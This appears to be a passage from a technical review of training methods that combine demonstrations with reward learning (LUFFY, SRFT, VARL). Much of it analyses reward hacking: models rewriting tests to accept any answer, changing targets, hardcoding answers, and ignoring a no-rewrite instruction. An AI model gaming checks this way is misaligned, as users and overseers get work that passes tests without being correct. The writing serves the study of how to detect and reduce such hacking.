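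A model can also solve the task in a way that is hard for people to review. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to repair faulty programs, with unit tests as the reward. The prompt included an instruction not to rewrite everything from scratch, but the model learned to do so anyway, whereas human programmers mostly made small edits. Even if the new code passes every test, a programmer has to read a whole program to check a small repair.

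### A demonstration in place of one sample

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, a method meant for problems the model can't yet solve. LUFFY replaces one of the eight solutions in each GRPO group with a demonstration written by DeepSeek-R1. Yan and colleagues kept only demonstrations whose final answers passed the check.

If the model's own seven solutions all fail, the demonstration has an advantage of 7/8. If four of them pass, its advantage is 3/8, and if all seven pass, it is zero. The weight on imitation therefore shrinks as the model learns each problem, whereas the mixed loss keeps that weight constant throughout.

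In its basic form, this method weights each demonstrated token by the probability the model already gives it, much as GOLD does. Training therefore mostly reinforced tokens that were already likely and did little for the unfamiliar ones the model most needed to learn. The model's entropy also collapsed faster than with reward alone, so its samples became too similar for it to keep exploring. To fix this, Yan and colleagues replaced the probability $p$ in the objective with $p/(p + 0.1)$. The table shows how strongly each version raises the logit of a demonstrated token, leaving out the advantage.

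| Current probability | Likelihood loss | Basic version | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The fix makes the model learn more from unlikely tokens, though still far less than the likelihood loss would.

Yan and colleagues report that LUFFY scored an average of 6.4 points higher than earlier reward-only methods on six mathematics benchmarks. It also trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on problems too hard for the model to learn from reward alone. The researchers consider the answer check largely safe from reward hacking and evaluate the models by accuracy. Their view is reasonable for mathematics, where the model can't edit the answer key, but a correct answer with invented reasoning still counts as accurate.

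### Weights that follow entropy

*SRFT* keeps LUFFY's idea and adds an ordinary likelihood loss. It is meant to prevent two problems: reward training can make a model too certain too early, and it can make the model forget what it learned from demonstrations. The loss has four parts:

$$L_{SRFT} = w_{ml} L_{ml} + L_{demo} + w_{+} L_{+} + L_{-}$$

$$w_{ml} = 0.5\, e^{-H}, \qquad w_{+} = 0.1\, e^{H}$$

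$L_{ml}$ is the likelihood loss on the demonstrations, and $L_{demo}$ is a reward loss on them, similar to LUFFY's. $L_{+}$ makes the model's own correct solutions more likely, and $L_{-}$ makes its wrong ones less likely. $H$ is the policy's entropy.

At an entropy of 1, the likelihood loss has a weight of 0.18 and the model's own correct solutions have a weight of 0.27. As entropy falls to zero, the first weight rises to 0.5 and the second falls to 0.1. The model therefore imitates less when it is uncertain, which is meant to stop demonstrations that differ greatly from its own writing from disrupting it. It also reinforces its own correct solutions less when it is very certain, which slows the fall in entropy.

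| Training | Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Reward alone | 49.3% |
| Likelihood alone | 54.3% |
| Likelihood, then reward | 54.5% |
| LUFFY | 55.5% |
| *SRFT* | 59.1% |
| *SRFT* with $w_{ml}$ fixed at 1 | 55.1% |
| *SRFT* with $w_{+}$ fixed at 1 | 56.2% |

The last two rows are an ablation that tests each weight's contribution. Since $w_{ml}$ never exceeds 0.5, fixing it at 1 at least doubles the weight on imitation, and this lowered the score by four points. No version omits the likelihood loss, so the ablation shows that too much of it hurts but doesn't measure how much a moderate amount helps. The comparison with LUFFY comes closest to measuring that, but the methods also differ in how they treat the model's own samples.

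These results are accuracy scores on tasks where the model can't alter the check. They don't show whether the likelihood loss limits hacking.

### One solution among many

In the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put both kinds of training under one objective by writing the likelihood loss as a policy gradient in which only the reference output earns a reward. They conclude that the two should reinforce each other.

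The shared form also shows how the two losses can conflict when a problem has many correct solutions. The check rewards all of them, while the likelihood loss favours only the one in the demonstration. The invented example below shows how each loss moves the logits of three possible solutions, first for a weak model and then for a strong one.

| | Demonstrated solution | Another correct solution | Wrong solution |
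|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model's probabilities | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Effect of the reward loss | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.16 |
| Effect of the likelihood loss | +0.90 | −0.10 | −0.80 |
| Strong model's probabilities | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Effect of the reward loss | +0.01 | +0.08 | −0.09 |
| Effect of the likelihood loss | +0.90 | −0.80 | −0.10 |

For the weak model, both losses mostly move probability away from the wrong solution. For the strong model, the likelihood loss mainly lowers the probability of a correct solution because its wording differs from the demonstration's.

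If the demonstration and the model's own solution are both correct, they earn the same reward, so in this simple setting even a small likelihood weight eventually leads the model to produce the demonstrated solution. This can be useful if the demonstration is easier to read, but it makes the writing worse if the model's own solution is clearer.

*SRFT* gives some evidence that the likelihood and reward gradients conflict in practice. In one set of runs, reward training reached an average accuracy of 49.4%, and likelihood training on demonstrations afterwards cut this to 37.4%. Adding a KL constraint raised it only to 38.3%, while likelihood training first and reward training second gave 52.5%. The later likelihood training also caused a sudden rise in entropy. The demonstrations came from a different model, so learning its way of writing may have disrupted solutions that already worked. These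 results are what one would expect if the two gradients conflicted, though they don't measure the gradients directly.

A developer can avoid some of the conflict by imitating only where the model is still weak. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, Hybrid Post-Training, which Lv and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this by using the reward loss when the policy's sampled solutions succeed often enough and the likelihood loss when they don't. CHORD, also from 2025, instead adds a weighted likelihood loss to the GRPO loss, so it closely resembles the mixed loss. A third approach in the survey, prefix sampling, gives the model the start of a demonstration and applies the likelihood loss to that part and the reward loss to the model's continuation, much as MIXER did for headlines. Jiang and colleagues discuss these methods as ways to balance imitation and exploration, and don't give hacking rates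 for them.

Using success to decide when to imitate has a weakness if the model can hack the check. A hacked solution counts as a success, so Hybrid Post-Training would switch to the reward loss just when imitation was needed. LUFFY has the same weakness, because the demonstration's advantage is zero if all seven of the model's solutions are hacks that pass. SRFT might do better, because a policy that repeats one trick has low entropy, which would push the weight of the likelihood loss up towards 0.5. These predictions follow from the formulas, and testing them would require a check that the model can hack.

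### When hacking pays

Under a pass-or-fail reward, a hack can earn no more than an honest solution. Its advantage comes from working more reliably. Suppose a model chooses between a hack that always passes and an honest attempt that passes with probability $q$. If a share $d$ of the demonstrations are hacks, training with the mixed loss settles at the probability of hacking $p$ where

$$\gamma\, p\,(1 - p)(1 - q) = (1 - \gamma)(p - d)$$

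The table compares clean demonstrations with a set in which 1.2% are hacks.

| Success rate of honest attempts | Mixing weight $\gamma$ | Hacking, clean demonstrations | Hacking, 1.2% bad demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 69% | 69% |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0% | 5% |

With $\gamma = 0.8$, clean demonstrations eliminate hacking on problems the model usually solves, but not on problems it usually fails. So the best argument for demonstrations here may be that they teach the model to solve more problems, which leaves it less to gain from cheating. This argument is separate from the one about plausible exploration, and it works only if imitation improves the model's ability and not just its wording.

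Khalifa and colleagues saw behaviour that fits this account. Some of their models started hacking when their true success rate stopped improving. OpenAI's o4-mini, which wrote their demonstrations, also cheated occasionally when it couldn't find a solution. But other models switched from correct solutions to hacking, so a lack of ability can't fully explain the behaviour.

### Shortcuts in the demonstrations

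Some of o4-mini's demonstrations were hacks. Khalifa and colleagues followed the common practice of keeping every demonstration that passed the check, but the model could hack this check, so the check couldn't filter them out. Of the 15,599 demonstrations that remained, about 1.2%, or fewer than 200, were hacks.

When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on reward without demonstrations, only two learned to hack. They then trained the other six on the demonstrations before reward training. After this, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3% of the time with greedy decoding, but Llama 3.1 8B still hardly hacked.

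The demonstrations also affected which hack the model learned. After imitating o4-mini, the Qwen model almost always rewrote the test to accept anything. A smaller Qwen model that learned to hack from reward alone never did this, and instead changed the target number to one it could reach.

As with the human conversations in the bargaining game, imitation made an exploit easier to find during reward training. With 2,000 demonstrations, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, three smaller models started hacking latest when the share was 5%.

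The reward hacking carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues counted solutions that passed the visible tests by hardcoding answers or using similar tricks. Among the passing solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share that used such tricks rose from 3% before training on Countdown-Code to 38% after. The increase is large, but the exact rates are uncertain because an AI monitor judged the solutions, and its agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial.

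Removing the hacked demonstrations before training kept hacking near zero in the same Qwen model, and its true success rate reached about 78%, the highest among the remedies tested. This is a good reason to filter demonstrations with a check that the model can't alter. It doesn't show that clean demonstrations protect a model against hacking, because this one hadn't hacked without demonstrations either. A stronger test would be whether clean demonstrations prevent hacking in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned from reward alone to hack about 60% of the time.

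These experiments also finish imitation before reward training begins. Running the two together would keep reinforcing both the few hacks in the data and the far more numerous honest solutions. In the simple model above, which effect is stronger depends on the mixing weight and on how often honest attempts succeed.

### A discriminator trained on demonstrations

Damani and colleagues use demonstrations during reward training, but put them into the reward instead of a likelihood loss. Their method, VARL, trains a discriminator to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's outputs, as Chaffin and colleagues did for captions. The reward is

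$$R(y) = \text{pass}(y) \times D(y)$$

where $\text{pass}(y)$ is 1 or 0 and $D(y)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $y$ is a demonstration. The discriminator keeps learning as the policy changes, so it can learn to recognise a new exploit once the exploit becomes common.

An ideal discriminator outputs $D(y) = \rho(y)/(\rho(y) + \pi(y))$, where $\rho$ is the probability of the output among the demonstrations and $\pi$ is its probability under the policy. If 10% of demonstrations use a hack and the policy always uses it, the hack gets a reward of about 0.09, while an honest solution resembling the other demonstrations gets nearly 1. Unlike the likelihood loss, this reward doesn't require any particular wording. The discriminator can also use only selected features of an output.

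Damani and colleagues tested VARL on Countdown-Code with a three-billion-parameter model and demonstrations from o4-mini, 10% of which were hacks. They first trained the model on these demonstrations. Further training on the check alone, with or without a KL penalty, led to hacking rates above 96%. With VARL the rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, close to the result of training on a check that the model couldn't alter. Hacking rose briefly around step 30, then fell, perhaps because the discriminator had learned to recognise it.

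The 1% hacking rate is lower than the theory predicts. If the policy matched the demonstrations exactly, it would hack 10% of the time, and an ideal discriminator would not reward it for hacking less. The policy's hacks may have looked different from o4-mini's, which would have made them easier for the discriminator to detect. It would be risky to count on this with other demonstrations.

The KL penalty's failure is easier to explain, because at the optimum the penalty preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs with equal reward. If a model initially hacks a problem 10% of the time and solves it 1% of the time, hacks remain ten times as common as solutions at any penalty strength. Damani and colleagues also tried penalties only up to $\beta = 0.01$, which is weak for a reward between 0 and 1. A much stronger penalty might have reduced hacking, but probably by preventing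 the model from learning much.

Multiplying the two signals mattered as well. When Damani and colleagues added them, a hack that the discriminator recognised still earned the full point for passing the check, and the result on Countdown-Code was clearly worse. The mixed loss is also a sum, so a large enough gain in reward can outweigh a drop in likelihood. But its penalty works differently from an added discriminator score, so this result doesn't show how well the mixed loss would do. Neither Damani and colleagues nor Khalifa and colleagues ran a likelihood loss alongside the reward in these tests, so their results can't be used to compare hacking rates with and without one. Countdown-Code would be convenient for that comparison, at several mixing weights and with both clean and contaminated demonstrations.

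The evidence on style is more directly about human writing. In program repair, the demonstrations were human programmers' fixes. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as training with the unit tests alone, but kept the edits about as small as the human ones. In story writing, an AI judge compared each story with a human one, replacing the mechanical check. Training on reward alone won slightly more comparisons than VARL, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. VARL's stories stayed closer to the human mix of styles.

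The discriminator is a learned reward, so it has its own weaknesses. When it was given complete stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. Damani and colleagues fixed this by giving it summaries of plot, style and tone instead. This requires a developer to decide in advance which features matter. In the two programming tasks, the discriminator received only the final code and not the reasoning before it, so its reward did not directly encourage the model to keep that reasoning readable.
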